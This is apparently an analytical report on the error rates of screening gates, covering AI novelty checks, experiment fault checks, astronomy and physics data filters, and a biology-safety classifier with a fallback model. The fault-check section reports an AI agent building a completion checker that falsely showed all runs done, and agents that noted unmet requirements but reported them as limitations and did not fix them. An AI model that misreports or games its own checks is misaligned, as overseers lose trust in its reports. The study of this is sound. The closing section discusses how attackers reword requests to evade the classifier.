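A novelty gate stops ideas that somebody has already published. If it misses one, the system wastes an experiment on known work. A false positive blocks a new idea, and although an agent can propose another for a few cents, the replacement may be worse.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested novelty checks for both misses and false positives. To measure misses, they had an AI model rewrite each of 95 papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference as four proposals for future work. The mildest disguise only changed "we did" to "we will". The hardest started from a different problem, renamed the method and removed the exact numbers. Each check then compared the proposal with up to 20 papers, including the original. To measure false positives, they repeated the test without the original, so the check should let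 the proposal through.

To measure false positives, Liu and colleagues needed ideas that were new at the time and turned out to be worth pursuing. An AI model generated 3,000 ideas from 30 recent papers. A second model looked for ideas with at least one contribution that appeared in papers published after March 2026 and none that appeared in earlier papers. The researchers drew 400 of these "later-realised" ideas.

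Most of the checks came from existing AI research systems, including both versions of the AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers, and CoI-Agent, which develops ideas from chains of related papers. Another was a filter Chenglei Si and colleagues had built for a study of AI-generated ideas. ClaimNov is Liu and colleagues' own check.

| Check | Disguised papers caught (of 380) | Stopped with the original removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas stopped |
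|---|---|---|---|
| Si's filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Si's filter caught every disguised paper, but it rejected almost everything, whether or not there was an original to find. CoI-Agent caught 12 fewer disguised papers but stopped only 3.8% of the later-realised ideas, compared with 96% for Si's filter. The two checks therefore seem to differ mainly in how well they discriminate, not in their thresholds.

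Some of the differences may come from what each system decides by default. The first AI Scientist rejects an idea if it has not reached a verdict after ten rounds of searching, while CoI-Agent passes an idea if its search finds nothing. Si's filter compares each idea with five papers and rejects it if any of them seems to match, which gives the filter five chances to produce a false positive.

ClaimNov's lead over CoI-Agent is less certain than it appears in the table. ClaimNov had six rejected ideas and CoI-Agent had 15, a difference that could be due to chance. Fourteen of CoI-Agent's 15 came from a single starting paper.

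### Judging claim by claim

ClaimNov breaks a proposal into claims, usually two or three, and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result. For each claim, it finds the closest claims of the same type in earlier papers. An AI model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete). A stronger model then reads all the ratings and decides whether any single paper already does substantially what the proposal describes.

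The breakdown helps because most good research combines something new with something known. When Liu and colleagues removed the breakdown and gave the final judge the eight most similar abstracts instead, the share of later-realised ideas that the judge stopped rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. An abstract on the same topic can look like the same work until someone lists what each paper contributes.

How the gate combines the claims matters even more. In another variant, the judge compared the proposal with earlier papers one at a time and rejected it if any paper seemed to establish a central claim. This variant caught all 380 disguised papers but stopped 56.8% of the later-realised ideas. A separate check modelled on a system called OpenNovelty showed the same pattern, stopping 11.5% of these ideas when rejection required earlier work to cover every contribution and 55.8% when covering one was enough.

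False positives build up here too. If a single match is enough to reject a proposal, ten independent comparisons, each with an 8% chance of a false match, would stop 57% of new ideas. Even a judge that made no mistakes would reject too many proposals under this rule, since a proposal can reuse a known method to answer a new question.

Two further tests used proposals that were partly known. In the first, Liu and colleagues added one contribution from an earlier paper to each of 100 ideas that had later been realised. ClaimNov passed 91, CoI-Agent 76 and the first AI Scientist 18. In the second, they took 62 papers that a leading conference had accepted even though a reviewer had called one contribution already known, and rewrote them as proposals. ClaimNov rejected 3% of these, CoI-Agent 10% and the first AI Scientist 53%.

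ClaimNov's low false positive rate comes with a high miss rate that the results on the disguised papers do not show. Human annotators reviewed 45 of the later-realised ideas and judged that 17 were not new, but ClaimNov had passed all 17. After a correction for how Liu and colleagues chose the 45, these verdicts imply that about 160 of the 400 ideas (40%) had already been done. ClaimNov stopped only six of the 400, so it would have missed at least 154 of these. The gap is too large to ignore, even though such judgements are difficult and only one annotator reviewed each idea.

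A smaller sample gave a similar result. Among 15 other generated ideas that an AI model had matched to an earlier paper, annotators agreed that nine were already done. A version of ClaimNov stopped one of the nine. The simpler judge that read abstracts stopped seven of them, but also stopped three of the six new ideas. ClaimNov is thus very good at recognising a disguised copy of one paper, but much weaker when an agent has independently arrived at something similar to existing work. It may suit a laboratory with cheap experiments, because repeating an experiment costs little and a lost idea may be valuable. If each experiment takes weeks, the stricter judge may be the better choice.

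Searching more papers also makes copies harder to catch. ClaimNov caught 35 of the 40 best-disguised copies when it searched 20 papers but only 28 when it searched about 200, and a real literature search covers millions.

### Faults in experiments and equipment

A fault check is meant to show whether an experiment ran as planned, but it can fail if the agent builds it from the wrong list of runs. In one *Into the Unknown* project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four groups of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of runs from the script instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

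Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient self-checking in 58. In 34 of them, the agent noticed that it had not met a requirement but did not try again, often reporting the shortfall as a limitation instead. A gate that detects faults is of limited use if the agent can report them without fixing them.

OmniScientist leaves less of the fault checking to the agent. Its code stops any program that runs for more than 150 seconds, after which the agent can correct it and run it again. If the whole experiment collapses, the system goes back to choosing an idea, at most twice, and then halts. But Li and colleagues apply the same rule to an experiment that finds no effect. A well-run experiment that finds nothing is sound work, so sending it back is a false positive by the fault gate. If many systems did this, their published results would lean towards positive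 findings.

In a robotic laboratory, whether to retry or stop depends on what a retry would do to the samples and equipment. Reading a thermometer again takes seconds and uses nothing up. Repeating a pipetting step may put a second dose in the same well, and repeating an arm movement after a collision may break the arm. A sensible gate would therefore repeat measurements automatically, return malformed commands to the agent before they reach the hardware, and stop and wait for a person when the state of the apparatus is unknown.

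Repeating a measurement can remove most false alarms if they are random. If a sensor wrongly signals a fault in 2% of readings, a 500-step experiment would stop about ten times for no reason. If the gate required two alarms in a row, and the errors were independent, needless stops would fall to about one in every five experiments. Repeating the measurement would not help if the sensor had drifted, and a second sensor of a different type would be more useful in that case.

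It is harder to establish how often real laboratory gates raise false alarms. A log can list every command a gate refused and every run it stopped, but not which of them would have been safe. Someone has to inspect each case, or run a seeded test on equipment known to be working.

OmniScientist measured a false alarm rate in one of its own projects, which examined 750 seismic recordings that a public catalogue labelled as noise. It built a detector for brief signals that appeared on several components of the instrument at once. It then created artificial recordings with no real signal and set the detector's thresholds so that about 1% of them would trigger it. The measured rate was 1.07%. Li and colleagues report that the detector flagged 163 of the 750 recordings, when false alarms alone would account for about eight.

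The flagged share was about 30% on two types of broadband channel and 2.4% on a third type, which records strong shaking, so a rate measured on one instrument may not apply to another. The 1% figure also covers only the kind of noise that the artificial recordings imitate. A passing lorry could produce a real signal of no interest to seismologists.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A gate with two verdicts must treat a doubtful item as good or bad. The *Into the Unknown* judge could mark a criterion as undetermined, but a tie between its four gradings still counted as a failure. A third verdict, "inconclusive", separates a lack of evidence from evidence of a fault and shows which items to escalate.

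The two provenance checkers show what this can gain, because they have complementary strengths. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared them on 129 numbers they had not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable. A gate could pass a number if both checkers accept it, stop it if the LLM verifier rejects it, and send the rest to a reviewer. The table assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| Gate | Traceable numbers stopped | Unsupported numbers passed | Numbers to review |
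|---|---|---|---|
| Strict checker, two verdicts | 43 | 6 | 0 |
| LLM verifier, two verdicts | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Both checkers, three verdicts | 3 | 1 | 50 |

Compared with the LLM verifier alone, the three-verdict gate prevents ten misses but adds 50 reviews. It is therefore worth using if preventing one miss is worth more than the effort of five reviews. It is reasonable to assume a perfect reviewer for this task, since two annotators agreed on whether a number was traceable in 47 of 48 cases. However, three of the 27 numbers that the gate stopped were traceable, so a "fail" verdict does not prove that there is an error.

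For equipment, "inconclusive" could mean pausing and measuring again. If two thermometers disagree, the laboratory doesn't know the reaction's temperature, so it can't conclude that the reaction is too hot. A gate that could only pass or fail the run would have to either ruin it or ignore the warning.

The inconclusive verdict can also hide a gate's poor performance. A check that found everything inconclusive would have no false positives and no misses, but it would leave all the work to people. Developers should therefore report how many items get each verdict, and how many of the inconclusive ones turn out to be sound. At the rate in the table, an average submission, with 147 numbers, would leave about 57 for a person to trace, and probably more, because the sample contains an unusually large share of certified numbers. A laboratory without time to trace them all might review only the numbers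 that a paper's conclusions depend on.

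## What data filters in astronomy, physics and atmospheric science have discarded

Researchers seldom look at what a gate rejected. In the earlier example of 10,000 results, a laboratory that rechecked all 9,415 results that passed would find the ten misses but learn nothing about the 495 sound results among the 585 that the gate stopped. The results that passed would look just as good whether the false positive rate was 5% or close to zero.

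Astronomers and physicists faced this problem long before AI agents began doing research, because their instruments produce far more data than people can inspect. Some have measured what their filters wrongly reject. In a few well-documented cases, a filter delayed a discovery or nearly hid one.

### Three ways to find false positives

A seeded test works even when a gate rarely rejects sound items, because the testers can supply as many sound items as they need. But because the testers choose the items, they cannot measure how the gate treats kinds of discovery they did not think to include, and a gate may well flag discoveries more often than routine work.

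In a random audit, someone thoroughly investigates a random sample of real rejected items. If the laboratory audited 60 of its 585 rejected results, it would expect to find about 51 sound ones. It could then estimate that between 440 and 550 of all the rejects were sound, which would put the false positive rate between about 4.5% and 5.5%. Auditors can also sample more heavily from items just over the threshold, where they expect most of the errors, if they correct for the uneven sampling. Liu and colleagues made a correction of this kind in their audit of novelty checks.

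An audit of rejects finds few mistakes when nearly all the rejects are bad. In an earlier example, a gate screened 10,000 candidate proofs and stopped 8,910 invalid ones and five valid ones. A random audit of 60 rejects would have a 97% chance of finding none of the five valid proofs.

A laboratory can also test a gate without letting it block anything. The gate records what it would have stopped, and someone later checks how those items turned out. Physicists tested a new filter in a similar way at CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. According to *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*, they ran it on a copy of the filtering hardware that received the same data as the real system but did not control what CMS recorded. Such a trial blocks no sound work and tests the gate on the items it will actually face. But if the gate guards against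 serious hazards, a laboratory can safely run this trial only while another gate stays in force.

### Testing Kepler's Robovetter with simulated planets

NASA's Kepler space telescope watched about 200,000 stars over four years for the slight, regular dimming that occurs when a planet passes in front of its star. Instrument noise and changes in the stars themselves can look similar. In the final search, Kepler's software found 32,534 repeating signals. A program called the Robovetter then put each signal through a series of tests and, with minor exceptions, rejected any that failed one. It passed 4,034 as planet candidates.

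In *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (2017), Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues measured the Robovetter's errors using three sets of artificial signals. For the first set, they added simulated planets to the recorded images of 146,294 stars and ran the usual software. Each rejection of a simulated planet by the Robovetter was a false positive.

The other two sets contained noise but almost no planets. For one set, Thompson and colleagues turned the brightness records upside down, so a planet's dip became a bump, which the search ignores. Many kinds of noise look much the same either way up and still produced signals. For the other, they rearranged the four years of data, putting the last year first. This broke up the regular timing of real planets but kept the patterns of noise within each year. Any signal the Robovetter passed from either set was a miss.

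This method needs an automatic gate, since no human panel could judge tens of thousands of artificial signals exactly as it judged the real ones. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) notes that automation allowed the first attempt to measure both error rates of a Kepler catalogue.

Astronomers use "false positive" for a signal that is not a planet, but here it means a real planet that the gate rejects. Completeness is the share of simulated planets that pass the gate, which equals one minus the gate's false positive rate. Effectiveness is the share of false alarms that the gate catches. Reliability is the share of planet candidates that did not come from noise.

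| Signals | Completeness | Effectiveness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.2% | 99.6% | 97% |
| Weak signals from broadly Sun-like stars, with orbits of 200 to 500 days | 76.7% | 98.9% | 50.3% |

The weak signals with long orbits matter most in the search for planets like Earth. The Robovetter caught nearly 99% of the false alarms among them, yet about half of the candidates it passed were noise. The reason is the base rate. With effectiveness *E*, Thompson and colleagues calculate reliability as

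reliability = 1 − (signals rejected / signals passed) × (1 − *E*)/*E*.

For its reliability to be 50.3%, the Robovetter must have rejected about 45 signals in this group for every one it passed. With so many false alarms, passing just 1.1% of them is enough to produce about as many false candidates as real ones.

The same equation makes the reliability estimate sensitive to small changes in effectiveness. For weak, long-period signals from all types of star, the upside-down data gave an effectiveness of 98.5% and a reliability of 24%, while the rearranged data gave 99.1% and 51%. A difference of 0.6 percentage points in effectiveness therefore doubled the estimated share of candidates that are real planets.

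The false positive rate also depends on which planets are in the test. The Robovetter rejected 14.8% of the simulated planets but only 44 of 2,279 confirmed ones, or 1.9%. Neither figure is the rate for planets in general, because the simulated set included many planets with long orbits and weak signals, while most confirmed planets have clear signals. Some of the 44 rejections may have been correct, since new evidence suggests that at least three of the signals came from somewhere other than the target star.

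But most of the 44 were clear errors. Twelve of these planets, all with orbits shorter than 50 days, failed a test of the signal's shape. Thompson and colleagues had set the test's threshold to remove noise among long-period signals, and accepted the loss of some short-period planets. One of the twelve was Kepler-10b, a rocky planet that circles its star in less than a day. An earlier stage of the software had distorted its signal.

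### Letting users choose the threshold

Earlier Kepler catalogues kept a signal unless there was good evidence against it. For the final one, Thompson and colleagues accepted what they call "collateral damage" among real planets in return for fewer false candidates. A program searched for the thresholds that minimised

√[(1 − *E*)² + (*C* − 0.8)²],

where *C* is completeness and 0.8 was the target. They then adjusted the thresholds by hand, using known planets and known impostors, and tried to keep completeness above 70% for long orbits. They also published the code with two alternative sets of thresholds, one that keeps more planets and one that removes more noise.

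Users can also set their own threshold using the score that the catalogue gives each signal. Thompson and colleagues made 10,000 versions of each signal by randomly varying its measurements within their typical scatter, then ran the Robovetter on each version. The score is the share that passed. A low score shows that the signal passed only narrowly, but the score is not the probability that the signal is a planet.

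Among weak signals with long orbital periods, keeping only those that score above 0.6 raises reliability to 85% and leaves completeness slightly above 50%. Suppose 100 real planets of this kind reached the Robovetter. Using the figures for Sun-like stars, the standard thresholds would pass about 77 of them along with 76 false alarms. The stricter cut would pass about 50 planets and nine false alarms. Losing 27 planets to remove 67 false alarms is worthwhile if avoiding a false alarm is worth more than about 40% as much as finding a planet. The stricter cut might therefore suit an astronomer with little telescope time better than one looking for every possible Earth.

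The choice of cut matters much less for counting planets. Multiplying the number of candidates by the reliability and dividing by the completeness gives an estimate of how many real planets there were. Thompson and colleagues found that this estimate hardly changed with the cut. A gate with known error rates can therefore support an accurate total even if it rejects many sound items, but the correction does not identify those items.

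The test also doesn't cover everything that Kepler could have seen. The 85.2% is based only on simulated planets that the search had already found, and the search had its own threshold, which *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020) gives as 7.1σ. The catalogue contains none of the confirmed planets that orbit two stars, because their dips come at irregular intervals, which the search could not handle. All the simulated planets had regular orbits, so adding more of them would not have exposed this gap.

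### Collisions that nobody can recover

Anyone can rerun the Robovetter on Kepler's data, but data from collisions that CMS rejects can't be recovered. Protons collide in the detector about 40 million times a second. A first filter, the level-1 trigger, must accept or reject each collision within 3.8 microseconds and passes at most 100,000 a second, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). It therefore discards at least 99.75% of collisions. A second filter, which can use the full detector record, discards more before the rest are stored permanently.

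The limits on reading out and storing data determine how many collisions can pass, rather than a comparison of losses. Physicists decide only how to divide that number among the selection algorithms. In 2024 the level-1 trigger had 141 conventional algorithms, each designed for a particular kind of collision, and a collision passed if any one of them selected it. A false positive here is a collision worth studying that no algorithm selects. Adding an algorithm can save such collisions, whereas adding a check to a chain that every item must pass cannot. But each new algorithm also uses capacity that the others could have used.

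CMS has added two algorithms that look for anything unusual. AXOL1TL examines the particles and energy totals that the trigger has already reconstructed, while CICADA examines an earlier, image-like map of energy in the detector. Both come from autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress typical data and rebuild it. They rebuild unfamiliar data badly, and the error can serve as an anomaly score. The CMS algorithms keep data with high scores, whereas most anomaly gates block it.

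If an anomaly trigger may fill 1% of the 100,000 places, it can keep only one ordinary collision in 40,000. Under the normal model, its threshold must then be about 4.1 standard deviations above the average score for ordinary collisions. The trigger keeps 2% of collisions with new physics if their *d′* is 2, and 48% if it is 4. Doubling the number of places would raise these shares only to about 3% and 54%, so improving the detector from a *d′* of 2 to 4 helps far more than doubling the storage.

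In 2024, the two algorithms selected more than four billion collisions, according to the CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026). Almost 740 million of these would otherwise have been lost, because no other level-1 algorithm selected them. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, reports that these extra collisions account for less than 1% of the level-1 trigger's total rate.

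Most of the 740 million collisions rescued each year are probably ordinary, so that figure is not a count of the older algorithms' false positives. Vami describes searching these collisions for new physics as the next step. The best evidence that AXOL1TL's scores are meaningful is that its selection included two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, although nobody had programmed it to look for them, and that it favoured the rarer Z boson more strongly.

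The CMS Collaboration found that the algorithms tend to select collisions with many particles and a lot of energy, which conventional algorithms usually keep anyway. A new particle that left only a faint trace might therefore still get an ordinary score. Changes in the beam or the detector can also shift the scores, so physicists must monitor the algorithms and retrain them regularly.

Physicists trained both algorithms on "zero bias" data, a random sample of collisions that CMS records whether or not the trigger would have selected them. Such a sample can also be used to check what the trigger discards, but it is far too small to find the rarest events. A process that occurs in one collision in a billion happens about every 25 seconds, but if CMS recorded 1,000 random collisions a second, it would record that process only about every 12 days.

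CMS introduced a fifth version of AXOL1TL in 2025. The conference paper *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026) compares what fraction of several simulated signals the old and new versions keep at each trigger rate. Comparing them at the same rate prevents one version from looking better only because its threshold is lower. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* (2026) reports that ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector at the LHC, deployed its first anomaly trigger, GELATO, for 2026.

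Filters designed for one discovery can hide another even after the data are stored. CMS physicists searched recorded collisions for a heavy particle whose decay produces two unusual jets, or sprays of particles. Vami reports that a filter for two-pronged jets helped them find a simulated signal with two prongs but did much worse than no filter when the signal had three. Five anomaly-detection methods outperformed the unfiltered search for both kinds of signal, although a search designed for the particular signal did better. In the real data, none of the five found an excess above 3σ.

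### The ozone values that NASA did not delete

NASA's software flagged a satellite's low ozone readings over Antarctica but kept them, and NASA's scientists say they were studying them almost a year before British scientists published their own measurements in May 1985. This contradicts a popular story that NASA missed the ozone hole because the software deleted the readings as errors, and found them only after the British paper appeared.

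*Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) includes an account from Richard McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team. The satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and the software flagged any reading of total overhead ozone below 180 Dobson units. Nobody had reported a reliable value that low before 1983. McPeters traced the story that the software had discarded the low readings to a television interview in which a colleague who had not been directly involved gave a wrong answer.

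*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that the limit also had a technical basis. The software calculated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The totals in these profiles ran from 200 to 650 units, so the software could not reliably process values far outside that range. The flag therefore correctly marked the numbers as inaccurate, even though the ozone loss was real.

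NASA was processing its data about nine months late. When it reached October 1983, in the middle of 1984, the number of flags suddenly rose. The team ruled out a fault in the satellite and then compared its readings with those of a trusted ground station at the South Pole. The station reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station was wrong because its operators had used the wrong wavelengths, but NASA did not know this and delayed its report. New data from the station agreed with the satellite in October 1984. In December the team submitted a summary to a conference held the following August.

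Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) largely supports NASA's account, but a reader's comment quotes an interview in which Joseph Farman, who led the British group, said that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. The December 1984 summary is good evidence that NASA acted before the British paper appeared, but the claim that the team noticed the flags promptly rests mainly on NASA scientists' memories.

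Farman also said that the software should have reported how much data it had set aside each month. That is good advice whichever account is right, because thousands of flagged values from the same place and month need an explanation, even if a single one may be an error. If NASA's account is correct, a rise in flagged values alerted the team. A lower limit would have produced fewer flags, but it would have let inaccurate values through and might have hidden the warning.

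Several earlier chances to detect the ozone hole had been missed. In 1978 a programmer on NASA's ozone team mapped the places where the software had failed to process satellite data from 1970 and 1971. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls that failures caused by very low ozone clustered over Antarctica, and that senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without explaining it. Kleespies regards the plot as an early sign of ozone loss, but this is uncertain because Bhartia and McPeters write that values near 200 Dobson units had appeared there since 1970 and that the later decline was what was surprising.

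In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin of the British group wrote to ask NASA whether satellites could confirm low ozone at the group's Antarctic station. The letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone forwarded it to the team that did. The British data were not in the shared archive either. Schmidt blames the delay more on poor communication than on the software. On this evidence, a second ground station with correct readings would have helped much more than changing the threshold.

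### A neutron-star merger behind a glitch

On 17 August 2017 the two LIGO detectors in the United States picked up gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars, the first such merger anyone had observed. About 1.1 seconds before the merger, a glitch (a burst of noise) lasting less than five milliseconds overloaded part of the Livingston detector. As a result, the rapid search registered the event only at the other detector, in Hanford, although the signal was stronger at Livingston (Abbott et al., 2017, *GW170817*).

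Other evidence kept the signal from being lost. A space telescope detected a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after the merger, and scientists who inspected the LIGO data by eye saw a clear signal at both sites. They cut out the data around the glitch and ran the search again. With data from Virgo, a third detector in Italy, they narrowed the source to 31 square degrees of sky, and astronomers then found its light.

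Automated programs routinely zero out the data around a glitch, which also removes any signal in the same interval. For GW170817, this removed only about 0.2 seconds of a signal that lasted about 100 seconds. Pankow, Chatziioannou and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigation of the instrumental noise transient in gravitational-wave data surrounding GW170817*, explain that the team used this quick method first because the light from the merger was likely to fade within hours or days. For the later analysis, the team modelled the glitch and subtracted it, which preserved more of the signal. Pankow and colleagues tested the subtraction on simulated mergers added to data with similar glitches and found that it caused very little bias.

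*Assessing and Mitigating the Impact of Glitches on Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation* (2023) reports that 17 of the first 90 gravitational-wave events (19%) occurred within a second of a glitch. LIGO would have lost all 17 if it had discarded every event that close to a glitch. Removing only the damaged part of a record can avoid most of that loss without making the glitch detector less sensitive.

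### When suspicion was right

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light. The particles travelled 730 km through rock from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, and apparently arrived about 60 nanoseconds too early. The result was about six standard deviations from zero, so chance was a very unlikely explanation.

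An equipment fault was still far more likely than a failure of relativity. Suppose one in 100 experiments of this kind has a hidden timing error large enough to explain the result, and the chance that neutrinos outrun light by this much is one in a million. If both would produce the same data, the fault is 10,000 times more probable. Recording more neutrinos would not change those odds, because a constant timing error affects all of them. Neutrinos from a 1987 supernova had also travelled at the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, although their energy was much lower.

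*Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (Giacomelli, 2013) describes how the team found the cause. An 8.3 km cable carried the time signal from the surface to the underground detector. When team members measured the cable's delay in December 2011, they found that a poor connection had added about 73 nanoseconds. Correcting for this made the measured speed too low, which was also unexpected. A few days later, colleagues found a second error, in the data recording system's clock.

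The final version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports that, with both corrections, the neutrinos' arrival time differed from that expected at the speed of light by 6.5 nanoseconds, which was within the uncertainty. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam using the 2012 dedicated data* (2012) reports a difference of 0.6 nanoseconds from a dedicated run in May 2012, also consistent with zero.

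In late 2011 the team had also repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of protons. This removed one possible source of error but could not expose the bad connection, because the repeat used the same cable. Muons, particles from cosmic rays, provided better evidence. Only about two a week crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector, but several years of them showed that OPERA's timing had shifted in 2008 and stayed wrong until the end of 2011.

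A gate would have been right to hold OPERA's result until someone had measured the cable, which would have delayed the result by a few months. Deleting the result as impossible would have been worse, because the fault would have stayed in the equipment. The ozone team also held a surprising result while it looked for independent evidence. This was reasonable, but the evidence it found was wrong.

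### What case histories cannot show

The known cases of wrongly rejected data are a biased sample, because a rejected discovery becomes known only if someone later recovers it. The ozone hole returned every spring, and several groups were measuring ozone in Antarctica. Schmidt thinks that if Farman's group had not reported it, another group soon would have. The neutron-star merger produced gamma rays and a clear signal at a second detector. If a filter rejected a brief event that only one instrument had recorded, probably no one would find out. The number of lost discoveries could therefore be much larger than the number of known cases.

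Hindsight also distorts the picture in the opposite direction, because few people write about correct rejections. Glitches like the one at Livingston occur every few hours in each LIGO detector. If they occurred every four hours, each detector would have had about 700 in the 117 days of joint observation that included the merger, but only one became famous. OPERA's loose cable is well known because the team announced the result before finding the fault. Laboratories correct many similar faults without publishing anything.

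A list of famous cases therefore cannot give a false positive rate or show whether a threshold is too strict, but testers can use it to choose what to put in a seeded test. They could include readings outside the calibrated range, as in the ozone data, and real signals that overlap with instrument noise, as at Livingston. They could also include timing faults like OPERA's, so that a gate cannot score well by passing everything surprising.

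## Screening in use: Claude Fable 5's biology block and DNA orders

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a gate that blocked almost every question about biology, although the company expected many of those questions to be harmless. In August Anthropic retrained the gate and reported far fewer blocks, but the gate still keeps most professional biologists from using the model for their research. Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem but handle doubtful requests differently.

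### The launch

Fable 5 was the first public model based on Mythos 5, which Anthropic had considered too risky to release. Fable 5's biology block consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for restricted biology in users' requests and the model's output. When a classifier flags something, a less capable model answers instead. At launch this fallback was Opus 4.8, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, and by August it was Opus 5.

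Researchers were angry that the switch would sometimes happen without the user knowing. Anthropic soon agreed to show an alert. A hidden fallback is worse than a visible one because a scientist who doesn't know about it can't report the mistake, and may assume a weak answer is the best Fable 5 can do.

Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, complained that the model would block people who use AI to work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The company's own publicity showed how much these users might lose. pharmaphorum reports that a version powered by Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and produced promising candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. Anthropic also tested the model on designing the viral shells that carry gene therapies into cells. It saw promise but warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

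Anthropic answered the critics by citing its own tests, in which Fable 5 handled 95% of cases without a fallback. That figure appears to cover every kind of use, so it is weak evidence of how often the gate diverts biology requests. If 3% of requests concerned biology, the gate could divert all of them and Fable 5 could still answer 95% of requests overall, with the other 2% diverted for reasons such as cybersecurity.

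### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic gave its reasons for the block in August, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and the company's tests suggested that it could give an attacker help unavailable elsewhere. The company accepted many false positives because the possible harm was catastrophic, which is the catastrophic-loss argument.

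Telling legitimate researchers from attackers is also hard. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on a snake venom that sharply lowers blood pressure. An attacker can present a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably still run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

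A precise classifier takes time to build, and Anthropic says that the alternative to a very broad block was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months. Compared with that delay, biologists lost little from the block, since they could use an Opus model either way, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner. This reasoning justifies a temporary block better than a lasting one, because once a better classifier is ready, the alternative to the broad block is a narrower one rather than a delay.

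### The safety margin

Some of the false positives were intentional. Anthropic divides biology requests into clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use (the same knowledge could serve a good or a harmful purpose) and clearly harmful. The gate is meant to stop the dual-use and harmful requests, and it also stops some very likely benign ones, a group Anthropic calls the safety margin. At launch the margin was so wide that it included almost everything.

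Blocking something that is very likely benign can be the right decision under the expected-loss rule. With the earlier losses of 10 units for a false positive and 1,000 for a miss, the threshold for blocking was about a 1% probability of harm. A fallback to a weaker model strengthens the case for a margin, because the user still gets an answer. If that answer is worth 80% as much, a false positive loses only 2 units and the threshold falls to 0.2%. But the weaker model may also help an attacker. If it gives half as much help, the block prevents a loss of only 500 units and the threshold rises to 0.4%.

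A margin also guards against disguised requests. Suppose that the scores of sound and bad requests are normally distributed with the same spread, their means are three standard deviations apart, and the threshold is halfway between them. The gate then catches 93% of bad requests and flags 7% of sound ones. If attackers reword their requests to lower the scores by half a standard deviation, the catch rate falls to 84%. Lowering the threshold by the same amount restores the 93%, but the gate now flags 16% of sound requests. Honest users are therefore blocked more often because attackers disguise their requests, and some of these blocks will look absurd when judged only by the users' own questions.

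A harmless question that falls in the margin is still a false positive, but it does not mean the gate has malfunctioned. A more useful criticism is that the margin is too wide, and testing that would require measuring how many disguised hazards the margin catches. Anthropic has published a diagram of the margin but has not given a probability for either edge.

### The August retraining

The classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of rules that separate restricted from permitted content. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and produced new training data from the revised rules. It then retrained the classifier and announced the change on 7 August 2026.

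Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, explain symptoms or teach biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. That admission is stronger evidence of blocked work than any single complaint because it comes from the company that runs the gate.

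In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. This is a large improvement for users, but it measures the change in the number of flags, not the false positive rate. The table shows why with an invented example in which Fable 5 receives 10,000 biology requests, of which 9,000 are everyday questions and 1,000 are dual-use research.

| Gate | Everyday questions blocked | Dual-use requests blocked | Total blocked |
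|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 8,500 | 1,000 | 9,500 |
| Retrained, no dual-use requests missed | 425 | 1,000 | 1,425 |
| Retrained, 10% of dual-use requests missed | 525 | 900 | 1,425 |

Both versions of the retrained gate cut fallbacks by exactly 85%, but one still stops every dual-use request and the other lets 100 through. Readers cannot tell from the overall drop which happened. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the change.

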